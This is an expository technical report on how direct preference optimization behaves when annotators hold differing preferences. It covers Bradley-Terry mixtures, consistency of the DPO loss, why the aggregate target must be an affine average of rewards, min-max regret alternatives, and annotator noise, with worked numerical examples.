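# When direct preference optimization finds the best policy for users who disagree

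## Background: training one policy on many people's choices

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the judgments to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model on the judgments with a single loss, much as one would train a classifier. It performed well in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the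 standard reinforcement-learning method.

Developers still commonly use DPO to build models. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, lists DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the key paradigms of modern post-training. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 language models both went through a DPO stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). People no longer label all of the preference pairs. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took a large model's answer as the winner and a much smaller model's answer as the loser. Disagreement among people matters where people supply the labels, as they did for the Reddit summaries.

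The derivation of DPO, like RLHF, assumes that all of these people share one reward function. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that DPO and related methods change the optimization method but keep RLHF's single-reward statistical model, while real datasets pool choices from anonymous annotators with different tastes, values and expertise. Understanding how this affects the trained model requires knowing where the derivation uses the shared reward.

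### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A prompt $x$ is what the user types, and a response $y$ is a complete answer to it. A policy $\pi$ gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, so a language model is a policy. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. To collect comparison data, developers sample two responses to a prompt, show them to a person and record the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The dataset is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with no scores and often no record of who made which choice.

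Getting from choices to scores takes a model of how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The better response's chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5, beyond which a larger lead adds almost nothing. This flattening of the logistic curve $\sigma$ causes most of the problems discussed later.

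Inverting the formula gives the reward difference between two responses as the log-odds of choosing one over the other, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This works only because people's choices are noisy. If someone always picked the better response, their choices would reveal how they rank the responses but not how far apart the rewards are. Even noisy choices reveal only reward differences, because adding any function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change any choice probability. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only in this way.

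*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user's utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and that the user chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$. The number $\kappa$ measures how sharply choices depend on utility. When it is large, a small difference in utility makes the choice nearly certain. The paper writes $\beta$ for this number, but this report uses $\kappa$ because $\beta$ has another meaning in DPO. Where $\kappa$ does not appear, it is included in the reward, $r = \kappa u$.

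### The objective and its solution

Suppose for now that the reward is known. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes, for every prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The strength of the penalty is set by $\beta$. They use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

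This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the expression to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy: the reference policy, reweighted exponentially by reward. The reweighting can be drastic. At $\beta = 1$ a response that leads another by one point of reward gains a factor of 2.7 in relative odds; at $\beta = 0.1$ the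 factor is about 22,000.

Knowing the formula does not make it usable, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write.

### Deriving DPO

DPO gets around $Z(x)$ by running the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the induced reward of $\pi^*$. Any policy $\pi$ has one: $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the reward for which $\pi$ would be the optimal policy. The second, awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it drops out of any difference:

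$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2).$$

A reward difference is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Substituting the right-hand side into it yields the probability of each human choice as a function of the optimal policy, with no separate reward left in the expression. One can then treat the policy as the unknown and look for the one under which the recorded choices are most likely. Maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing

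$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is a direct loss: it takes preference data and the policy itself, with no separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, every reward is equivalent to exactly one induced reward, so considering only induced rewards loses no generality.

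Induced reward measures a change from the reference policy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that a policy can therefore rank a pair correctly by induced reward and still give the better response the lower probability, and that both responses may lose probability in training. Suppose the reference policy favors the worse of two responses by ten to one, the better response's reward is one point higher, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then lowers the odds to 3.7 to one, still in favor of the worse response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat cases like this as evidence against the equivalence of the two methods. But the substitution holds for any reference policy, and the 3.7-to-one policy also maximizes the RLHF objective.

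If people choose with sharpness $\kappa$ and the objective uses unscaled utilities, the same steps give a loss that multiplies the log ratios by $\kappa\beta$. The developer sets $\beta$, while $\kappa$ describes the people making the choices.

This derivation uses $r$ both as the reward the policy should maximize in the objective and as the reward that generated the labels in the Bradley-Terry model. The substitution works because the two are the same function, which is true for a single person or a population with a single taste.

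### Users who differ

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop that assumption and divide the population into user types. A type $u$ is a group of people who share one reward function $r_u$, and it makes up a share $w_u$ of the population. Within each type, people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with their own $r_u$. If a developer puts a pair of responses to a randomly drawn user, the first one wins with probability

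$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sum_u w_u\,\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1)-r_u(x,y_2)\big).$$

This is the population win rate, an average of the types' choice probabilities. In anonymous data, each label is a draw from it.

When a single policy has to serve everyone, the target is the average reward $\bar r(x,y) = \sum_u w_u\,r_u(x,y)$, a choice that needs its own justification. With this target, the first half of the derivation still holds. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\bar r(x,y)/\beta)$, and differences in its induced reward equal differences in average reward. The next step fails because substituting those differences into the Bradley-Terry formula gives $\sigma(\bar r(x,y_1)-\bar r(x,y_2))$, the logistic function of an average, whereas the labels follow an average of logistic functions. Shirali and colleagues trace DPO's error to this mismatch, since the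 method is right only to the extent that the two expressions are close.

The model of types also assumes that everyone's rewards are on the same scale. A type whose members choose carelessly produces the same labels as a type whose members hardly care. Echenique and colleagues explicitly state the corresponding assumption in their setting, which amounts to one $\kappa$ for all labelers.

Often no single reward can reproduce the population's win rates. Wills and colleagues show that one can only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. Shirali and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common types of user, one with rewards 1, 2 and 3 for three responses and the other with 1, 2 and 4. Both types rank the responses the same way. In the pooled choices, the second response beats the first with log-odds of 1, and the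 third beats the second with log-odds of 1.424. Under a single reward, the third would have to beat the first with log-odds of 2.424, the sum of the two, but the actual figure is 2.398. The discrepancy is tiny, but neither more data nor a larger network will remove it, because it is a property of the population. In such a case, DPO or RLHF fits the reward of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", a person who does not exist but whose tastes best explain everybody's choices.

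### One pair, two types

With only two responses, there is only one win rate to fit, so a single reward can always match it exactly. The policy can still be wrong. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of the population is type A and slightly prefers response $y_2$, while the other 10% is type B and finds $y_2$ offensive.

| | Share | Reward of $y_1$ | Reward of $y_2$ | Lead of $y_2$ | Chance of choosing $y_2$ |
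|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90% | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 62.2% |
| Type B | 10% | 0.5 | −10 | −10.5 | 0.003% |
| Population average | | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 56.0% |

$y_2$ has the lower average reward, but it wins 56% of comparisons. A single person whose rewards were the averages in the bottom row would choose it only 35% of the time.

In a gradient step on the DPO loss, each of these labels raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight equal to the probability that the current policy's induced reward assigns to the opposite choice. Let $q$ be the probability that $y_2$ wins under the induced reward. The 56% of labels that favor $y_2$ then have weight $1-q$, and the 44% that favor $y_1$ have weight $q$. Their effects cancel at $q = 0.56$, where $y_2$ leads by 0.24 in induced reward, although it should trail by 0.6. If the reference policy gives the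 two responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy DPO learns gives $y_2$ about 92% of the time, while the optimal policy gives it 0.25% of the time.

The labels barely reflect how strongly type B feels. Someone who finds $y_2$ offensive and someone who finds it slightly nicer each give one label per comparison, though the second person's labels match their preference somewhat less reliably. If type B's reward for $y_2$ were −3 instead of −10, $y_2$ would have the higher average reward and the optimal policy would favor it, but its win rate would rise only from 56.0% to 56.3%.

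Disagreement does not always make the win rate favor the wrong policy. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. Each response in a pair wins 50% of the time, however strongly the groups feel. The average rewards are also tied, so the win rate points to the right policy. The case of the offended minority differs because only the minority feels strongly, and its preferences fall where the logistic curve is flat.

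Comparison data give the average of people's choice probabilities, while the objective is the average of their rewards. When does a policy trained on these data also maximize the average reward, and when it doesn't, what else would developers have to ask people?

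## What it means for a preference loss to be consistent

An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into an estimate of an unknown quantity. It is consistent if the estimates converge to the true value as the dataset grows without limit. For example, the share of heads in a series of coin flips is a consistent estimator of the coin's bias, but the result of the first flip is not, because later flips never change it. In DPO, the dataset is the list of comparisons, the estimate is the trained policy, and the true value is the optimal policy.

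DPO is an M-estimator: it chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimize an average of losses, one for each data point $z_i$:

$$\hat\theta_n = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \rho(z_i;\theta).$$

Here $z_i$ is one labeled comparison and $\rho$ is $-\log\sigma$ of the amount by which the winner's induced reward exceeds the loser's. Shirali and colleagues note that most practical learning methods have this form. As the data grow, the average approaches the expected loss, and under mild conditions the estimate approaches the minimizer of the expected loss. So we can ignore sampling noise and check whether a loss is consistent by finding where the expected loss has its minimum. If the minimum is at the wrong policy, more data will bring the learned policy closer to that one.

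### Three claims that share the word

In the strict sense, a preference loss is consistent if its minimizer converges to the optimal policy.

A weaker form of consistency concerns only the ranking. Shirali and colleagues use "ordinal consistency" to mean that the induced reward puts responses in the same order as some target, and they describe what DPO learns from users who differ in these terms. A policy can have an induced reward that ranks responses correctly and still not be optimal. Suppose one response's reward is a point higher than another's, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time. A policy with twice the induced reward has the same ranking but gives the better response 88% of the time.

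Learning theorists use "consistent" for a third property. The ranking error is the share of comparisons in which the model's ranking disagrees with the label. This error jumps between 0 and 1 on each comparison, which makes it hard to minimize directly, so training minimizes a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. The surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error.

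When users differ, this third property can hold while the policy is badly wrong. In the earlier example of the offended minority, $y_2$ wins 56% of comparisons but has the lower average reward. DPO minimizes the logistic loss there, and by putting $y_2$ first it also achieves the lowest possible ranking error, 44%, even though the optimal policy puts $y_1$ first.

### When DPO is consistent for a shared reward

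If everyone shares one reward, DPO can be consistent in the strict sense. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, set out the conditions in detail. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the shared reward. Some parameter setting $\theta^*$ of the policy gives the optimal policy, and the expected loss has no other minimizer. The comparisons cover every direction in which the parameters could change the policy, and the $n$ comparisons are independent draws from a fixed sampling design $D$. Under these and some smoothness conditions, for large enough $n$ the trained policy falls short of the optimal one on the RLHF objective by at most

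$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big)$$

with high probability. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly the policy responds to each parameter, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about it ($\dagger$ denotes a generalized inverse). The shortfall is therefore large where the policy is sensitive and the comparisons are uninformative. Ten times as many comparisons cut the bound to a tenth. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior on $\theta^*$, so no other way of estimating the policy from these comparisons can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

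If the choice model is wrong, DPO misestimates the size of reward differences. Suppose labelers share one reward but choose at random one time in five. They then pick a response that leads by 5 points about 89% of the time instead of 99.3%, and DPO estimates a lead of 2.1. DPO still ranks the responses correctly, because labelers still pick the better one more often.

Whether data fit the Bradley-Terry model depends on how developers produced them, and data can fit even without human judgments. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model fits if each winner comes from one distribution and each loser, independently, from another. The OLMo 3 pairs have this structure because each winner is a large model's answer and each loser is a small model's. The reward that fits them is the log ratio of the two models'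 probabilities, which need not be anyone's reward. If developers instead make the winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

DPO can also fail because the policy class is too narrow. For example, a policy's only adjustable parameter might shift probability toward longer or shorter answers, while the best answer to a prompt is the medium-length one. No setting of the parameter makes the medium answer more likely than both the short and the long one, so DPO returns the best compromise available. Wills and colleagues distinguish this problem, which a larger network can solve, from preferences that no reward fits.

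Comparisons must also connect the responses. If labelers compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The loss then has many minimizers, and the data do not determine which pair is better. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity score that bounds how quickly errors shrink. When each response has its own free reward, the score equals the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, which is zero if the graph is disconnected. When responses share features, comparing one pair also provides information about others, but comparing near-duplicates provides little, however often people do it.

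Weak connections also matter in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. Two datasets that emphasize safety had low connectivity to the test set and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third, SHP, had the highest connectivity and reached 78%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82%, with less connectivity than SHP but larger reward differences. Sampling pairs from the model's usual outputs can be a poor way to connect responses. In a simulation by Han and colleagues where the reference policy heavily favored some responses, drawing pairs from it performed poorly, and a larger labeling budget helped little.

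The last condition is that the labels are independent. If every labeler sees the first label and copies it, the observed win rate stays at 0% or 100% no matter how many labels are collected. Milder dependence usually only slows convergence. Dependence matters more when users differ, because the number of annotators then matters as well as the number of labels. If 20 randomly chosen annotators supply 10,000 labels, there is a 12% chance that none of them belongs to a type that makes up a tenth of the population.

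### Does a low loss mean a correct ranking?

Two papers from 2026 appear to give opposite answers. Wills and colleagues apply standard results on logistic loss to DPO. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve and $P^*$ the highest accuracy, then every predictor $f$ satisfies

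$$P^* - P(f) \le \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}.$$

An excess loss of 0.005, for example, lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. This holds because the excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. When this divergence is small, the two probabilities are close, so the model can mispredict the majority's choice only when the majority is slim.

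Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for neural networks no standard surrogate loss, including DPO's, gives a meaningful guarantee of this kind. Their proof uses two nearly synonymous responses that every network in the class scores almost equally. If all the data consist of this pair and the same response always wins, even the best network can get its loss only slightly below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the loss from guessing at random. A network that slightly favors the wrong response has almost the same loss, but its ranking error is 100%.

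The two results are compatible because they measure excess loss from different baselines. Mohri and Zhong use the best network in the class, while Wills and colleagues use the best possible predictor. In the near-synonym example, the best possible predictor has zero loss, so both networks have an excess loss of about 0.69. The bound then allows an accuracy loss of 118 percentage points, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than 100.

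The counterexample also matters little when people share a reward that the network can represent. Near-synonyms then have nearly equal rewards, so each wins about half the time and ranking them wrongly adds almost no error. Mohri and Zhong themselves show that under these assumptions the best network does as well as the best conceivable predictor, so the guarantee from Wills and colleagues applies. The negative result matters when the labels distinguish between responses more sharply than the network can.

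To repair the ranking guarantee, Mohri and Zhong add a margin to the loss, so that the preferred response must lead by a set amount. Their version scales the margin with the difference in meaning between the responses, and it outperformed DPO in their experiments. But a margin also changes the reward lead that minimizes the expected loss. When the true lead is 1, a margin of 1 raises the learned lead to about 1.65. The ranking is correct, but the policy is no longer optimal, even when everyone shares a single reward.

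### A mixture of users is not Bradley-Terry

When users differ, the condition that fails first is the choice model, as the log-odds for the two types with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) showed. Shirali and colleagues prove this with products of probabilities, which also show why averaging over types breaks the model. The Bradley-Terry probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ can also be written $e^{r_i}/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$. Multiply these probabilities around a cycle of three responses, then do the same in the opposite direction. Both products have the numerator $e^{r_1+r_2+r_3}$ and the same three sums in the denominator. So if any single reward explains the choices,

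$$P(1\succ 2)\,P(2\succ 3)\,P(3\succ 1) = P(1\succ 3)\,P(3\succ 2)\,P(2\succ 1).$$

For the two types, the probabilities are:

| | Rewards (1, 2, 3) | Rewards (1, 2, 4) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 2 beats 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Response 3 beats 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| Response 3 beats 1 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 91.7% |

Each type passes the test on its own. For the pooled choices, the left-hand product is 0.269 × 0.194 × 0.917 = 0.0478 and the right-hand product is 0.083 × 0.806 × 0.731 = 0.0491. They differ because each pooled probability is an average over types. Multiplying averages produces cross terms, such as one type's choice probability on the first pair times the other type's on the second, and these terms do not add up to the same total on both sides.

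Some mixtures pass, such as the two equal groups with opposite tastes, whose choices fit a constant reward. But consistency also requires the fitted reward to be the one the policy should maximize, and in the case of the offended minority it is not.

### What DPO fits instead

If no reward reproduces the win rates, DPO still converges to something. Pukdee and colleagues work out what it is for any model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose labelers prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The expected loss on this pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which equals the entropy of the label plus

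$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Training cannot change the entropy, so it minimizes the loss by minimizing the average KL divergence between observed and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This projects the observed win rates onto the set of win rates that some reward could produce, meaning that training finds the closest ones in that set, as measured by this divergence.

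Three responses A, B and C have three pairwise win rates, which can be plotted as a point in a cube. A reward has only two independent differences among the three responses, so the Bradley-Terry win rates form a curved surface inside the cube. If the observed point is off the surface, DPO finds the nearest point on it, and the weights determine which point is nearest.

Suppose 40% of users have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other 60% are indifferent and choose at random. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each about 70% of the time. If a single reward produced the first two figures, A would have to beat C about 84% of the time. The projection depends on how often labelers see A with C, relative to each of the other two pairs:

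| A–C comparisons | Fitted: A beats B, B beats C | Fitted: A beats C | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% | 0.83 |
| Equally many | 64% | 76% | 0.57 |
| Eight times as many | 61% | 71% | 0.45 |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fit is about 6 points too low on the neighboring pairs and 6 points too high on A–C. More A–C comparisons move the A–C prediction closer to the observed 70% but make the other two predictions worse. The users and the optimal policy are the same in every row.

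Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection in a simulation with 16 items. They altered Bradley-Terry choice probabilities so that no reward fitted them but the projection stayed the same. They then trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned reward approached the same target with both the original and the altered probabilities. The average error in predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data but was still 6.6 points on the altered data.

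Wills and colleagues bound how much the misfit raises the loss using $c$, the amount by which the log-odds around a cycle of three randomly drawn responses fail to sum to zero. With a large enough network, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most about $\mathbb{E}[c^2]/24$. If scores are bounded and win rates stay away from 0 and 100%, it is also at least a constant times $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, so no network with bounded scores can remove it.

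The excess can be too small to notice even when the policy is far off. In the example where each pair is compared equally often, the misfit raises the average loss only from 0.612 to 0.620. DPO ranks the three responses correctly, but it learns a lead of 0.57 for A over B, when the lead in average reward is 2.

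## The average reward as the target

A loss is consistent only with respect to some target. So far the target has been the policy that maximizes average reward, but a developer could instead try to maximize the reward of the worst-off type, or the chance of winning a vote against any other policy. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that a loss trained on many people's preferences acts as a rule for combining them, often one that nobody has examined. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparison data leave little choice of target, because a target that combines the types' rewards one response at a time must be a weighted sum of them.

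### Why the aggregate has to be affine

Even if developers have unlimited comparisons from every type and know which type made each one, the choices reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant $c_u$, as with a single shared reward. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this kind of information "translation-scale measurability". Developers can use it to say whether type A gains more from a switch than type B loses, but not whether type B is worse off than type A.

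Let $f$ be the function that turns the types' rewards for a response, written as a vector $\mathbf r$, into a single score. The argument has four premises:

- The score of a response depends only on the types' rewards for that response.
- The policy that maximizes the score minus the KL penalty is the same whatever constants $\mathbf c$ one adds to the types' rewards.
- There are enough possible responses for the rewards to take any value in some range.
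- $f$ is continuous or monotone.

A policy that is optimal for a score has induced-reward differences equal to the differences in that score. By the second premise, then, $f(\mathbf r_2+\mathbf c)-f(\mathbf r_1+\mathbf c)$ cannot depend on $\mathbf c$. Setting $\mathbf c=-\mathbf r_1$ shows that it depends only on $\mathbf r_2-\mathbf r_1$, so we can call it $\psi(\mathbf r_2-\mathbf r_1)$, where $\psi(\mathbf r)=f(\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf 0)$. Going from $\mathbf 0$ to $\mathbf r+\boldsymbol\Delta$ by way of $\mathbf r$ then gives

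$$\psi(\mathbf r+\boldsymbol\Delta)=\psi(\mathbf r)+\psi(\boldsymbol\Delta).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Its solutions are the linear functions and some discontinuous ones, which the fourth premise excludes. So $f$ is the affine function $f(\mathbf r)=a_0+\sum_u a_u r_u$.

The formal statement by Shirali and colleagues uses a weaker second premise, that the constants must not change the ranking of responses. This isn't quite enough to show that $f$ is affine. For example, the exponential of the average reward always ranks responses as the average does, but it is not affine. If $f$ is continuous, an unchanging ranking implies only that $f$ is a function of a weighted sum. The affine result needs the policy itself to stay the same, which is how the paper's main text describes a well-defined problem.

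An example with two equally common types of users shows the problem with other aggregates. In the last two columns, type B's rewards are 5 points higher.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_1$, B raised | $y_2$, B raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Lowest reward | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Product of rewards | 6 | 5 | 16 | 30 |
| Average reward | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |

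In both versions, type A picks $y_2$ 95% of the time and type B picks $y_1$ 88% of the time, so no comparison data can distinguish the two versions. But the max-min rule, which selects the response with the highest minimum reward, switches from $y_1$ to $y_2$, and so does Nash welfare, the product of the rewards. The average reward is 0.5 higher for $y_2$ in both versions.

The affine result allows any weights, even negative ones. Equal weights require further premises, which economists worked out decades earlier. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) adapted a theorem of Milnor's to show that only the plain sum of utilities meets four conditions: (1) the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two; (2) an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher (Pareto); (3) swapping people's names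 changes nothing (anonymity); and (4) the ranking stays the same if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and a separate constant is added for each person. The Pareto condition makes the weights positive, and anonymity makes them equal. Each person counts equally, so each type's weight is its share of the population.

Another common defense of the average is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites for its own target. If individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) discusses Sen's objection that the theorem is not a proper foundation for utilitarianism, which would need independently formulated individual utilities and fixed weights. Rewards estimated from choices have the same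 problem, because it is unclear what one unit of a type's reward is worth.

### A target that uses regret

Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the expected reward it loses because the developer did not train the policy for that type alone:

$$R_u(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_u^*}[r_u(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)],$$

where $\pi_u^*$ is the policy that would be optimal if everyone were of type $u$. Any constant added to $r_u$ appears in both terms and cancels, so this target is as well defined as the average.

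It does not contradict the proposition, because it violates the first premise. How much a user type regrets a response depends on what else the model could have written. Shirali and colleagues note that, for the same reason, the proposition also does not apply to the Borda score, which is a response's chance of beating a randomly sampled alternative.

In the example above, ignoring the KL penalty, type A loses 3 points if the policy always answers $y_1$, and type B loses 2 if it always answers $y_2$. The policy with the smallest maximum regret gives $y_2$ 60% of the time, so that each type loses 1.2. A policy that maximizes the average reward would give $y_2$ every time. The 60% would stay the same even if type B were one person in a thousand. Some people will see this as protection for minorities, but it also makes the result depend on how finely the developer divides the population, since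 any small group with unusual tastes can determine the policy once it counts as a type.

Min-max regret also depends on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the example had a third response, worth 0 to type A and 5 to type B. If the model must choose a single response, the largest regret stays at 3 for $y_1$, rises from 2 to 4 for $y_2$, and is 5 for $y_3$. The choice therefore switches from $y_2$ to $y_1$, although nobody has changed their mind about either and the new response has the largest regret of the three.

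### Does a point of reward mean the same to everyone?

The average treats type A's gain of 3 as outweighing type B's loss of 2, which relies on the assumption that both types' rewards are on the same scale. If instead type $u$ has its own sharpness $\kappa_u$ and its utility is $v_u$, its choices reveal only the product $\kappa_u v_u$. The average reward is then

$$\bar r(y)=\sum_u w_u\,\kappa_u\,v_u(y),$$

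an average of utilities that gives extra weight to people who choose decisively.

Suppose half the population prefers $y_1$ by 1 unit of utility and the other half prefers $y_2$ by 1.5 units. $y_2$ has the higher average utility. But if $\kappa$ is 1 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, people in the second half pick $y_2$ only 68% of the time. Their measured preference is 0.75, compared with 1 for the first half, so $y_1$ ranks higher.

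This is the weakest premise in the case for averaging. If the $\kappa_u$ could be anything, the target would have to rank policies the same way however each type's rewards were rescaled and shifted, and no weighted sum over several types does. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that with utilities this hard to compare, the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives leave only dictatorship, where one person's preferences decide. Aouad and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that choice noise has the same distribution for all users. They describe users whose choices hardly vary as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". But an expert can easily tell which of two answers is better without caring much which one the model gives.

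Evidence suggests that annotators differ in how consistent they are. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, examines cases where one person rated nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. On these pairs, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

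The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. If permissive people were also noisier when comparing responses, the average reward would understate how much they care, and the policy would be stricter than the one that maximizes average utility.

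These are ratings, though, so they do not measure $\kappa$. Part of the correlation may also be mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. This is mildly reassuring if the types are demographic groups, whose average noise may be similar. It is less reassuring if the types are groups with different opinions about harm, because those opinions were correlated with inconsistency.

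Developers could try to estimate the noise and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a rationality parameter, which plays the role of $\kappa$. This can work when everyone shares one reward, because careless annotators agree with the others less often. When rewards differ too, developers can still learn only the product from the choices. Ghafouri and colleagues also object that an answer with no opinion behind it differs in kind from a weak preference and needs different treatment.

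Asking annotators for scores instead of choices doesn't solve the problem either. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, notes that they use the 0–100 scale differently and that pooling their scores mixes up these differences with the reward.

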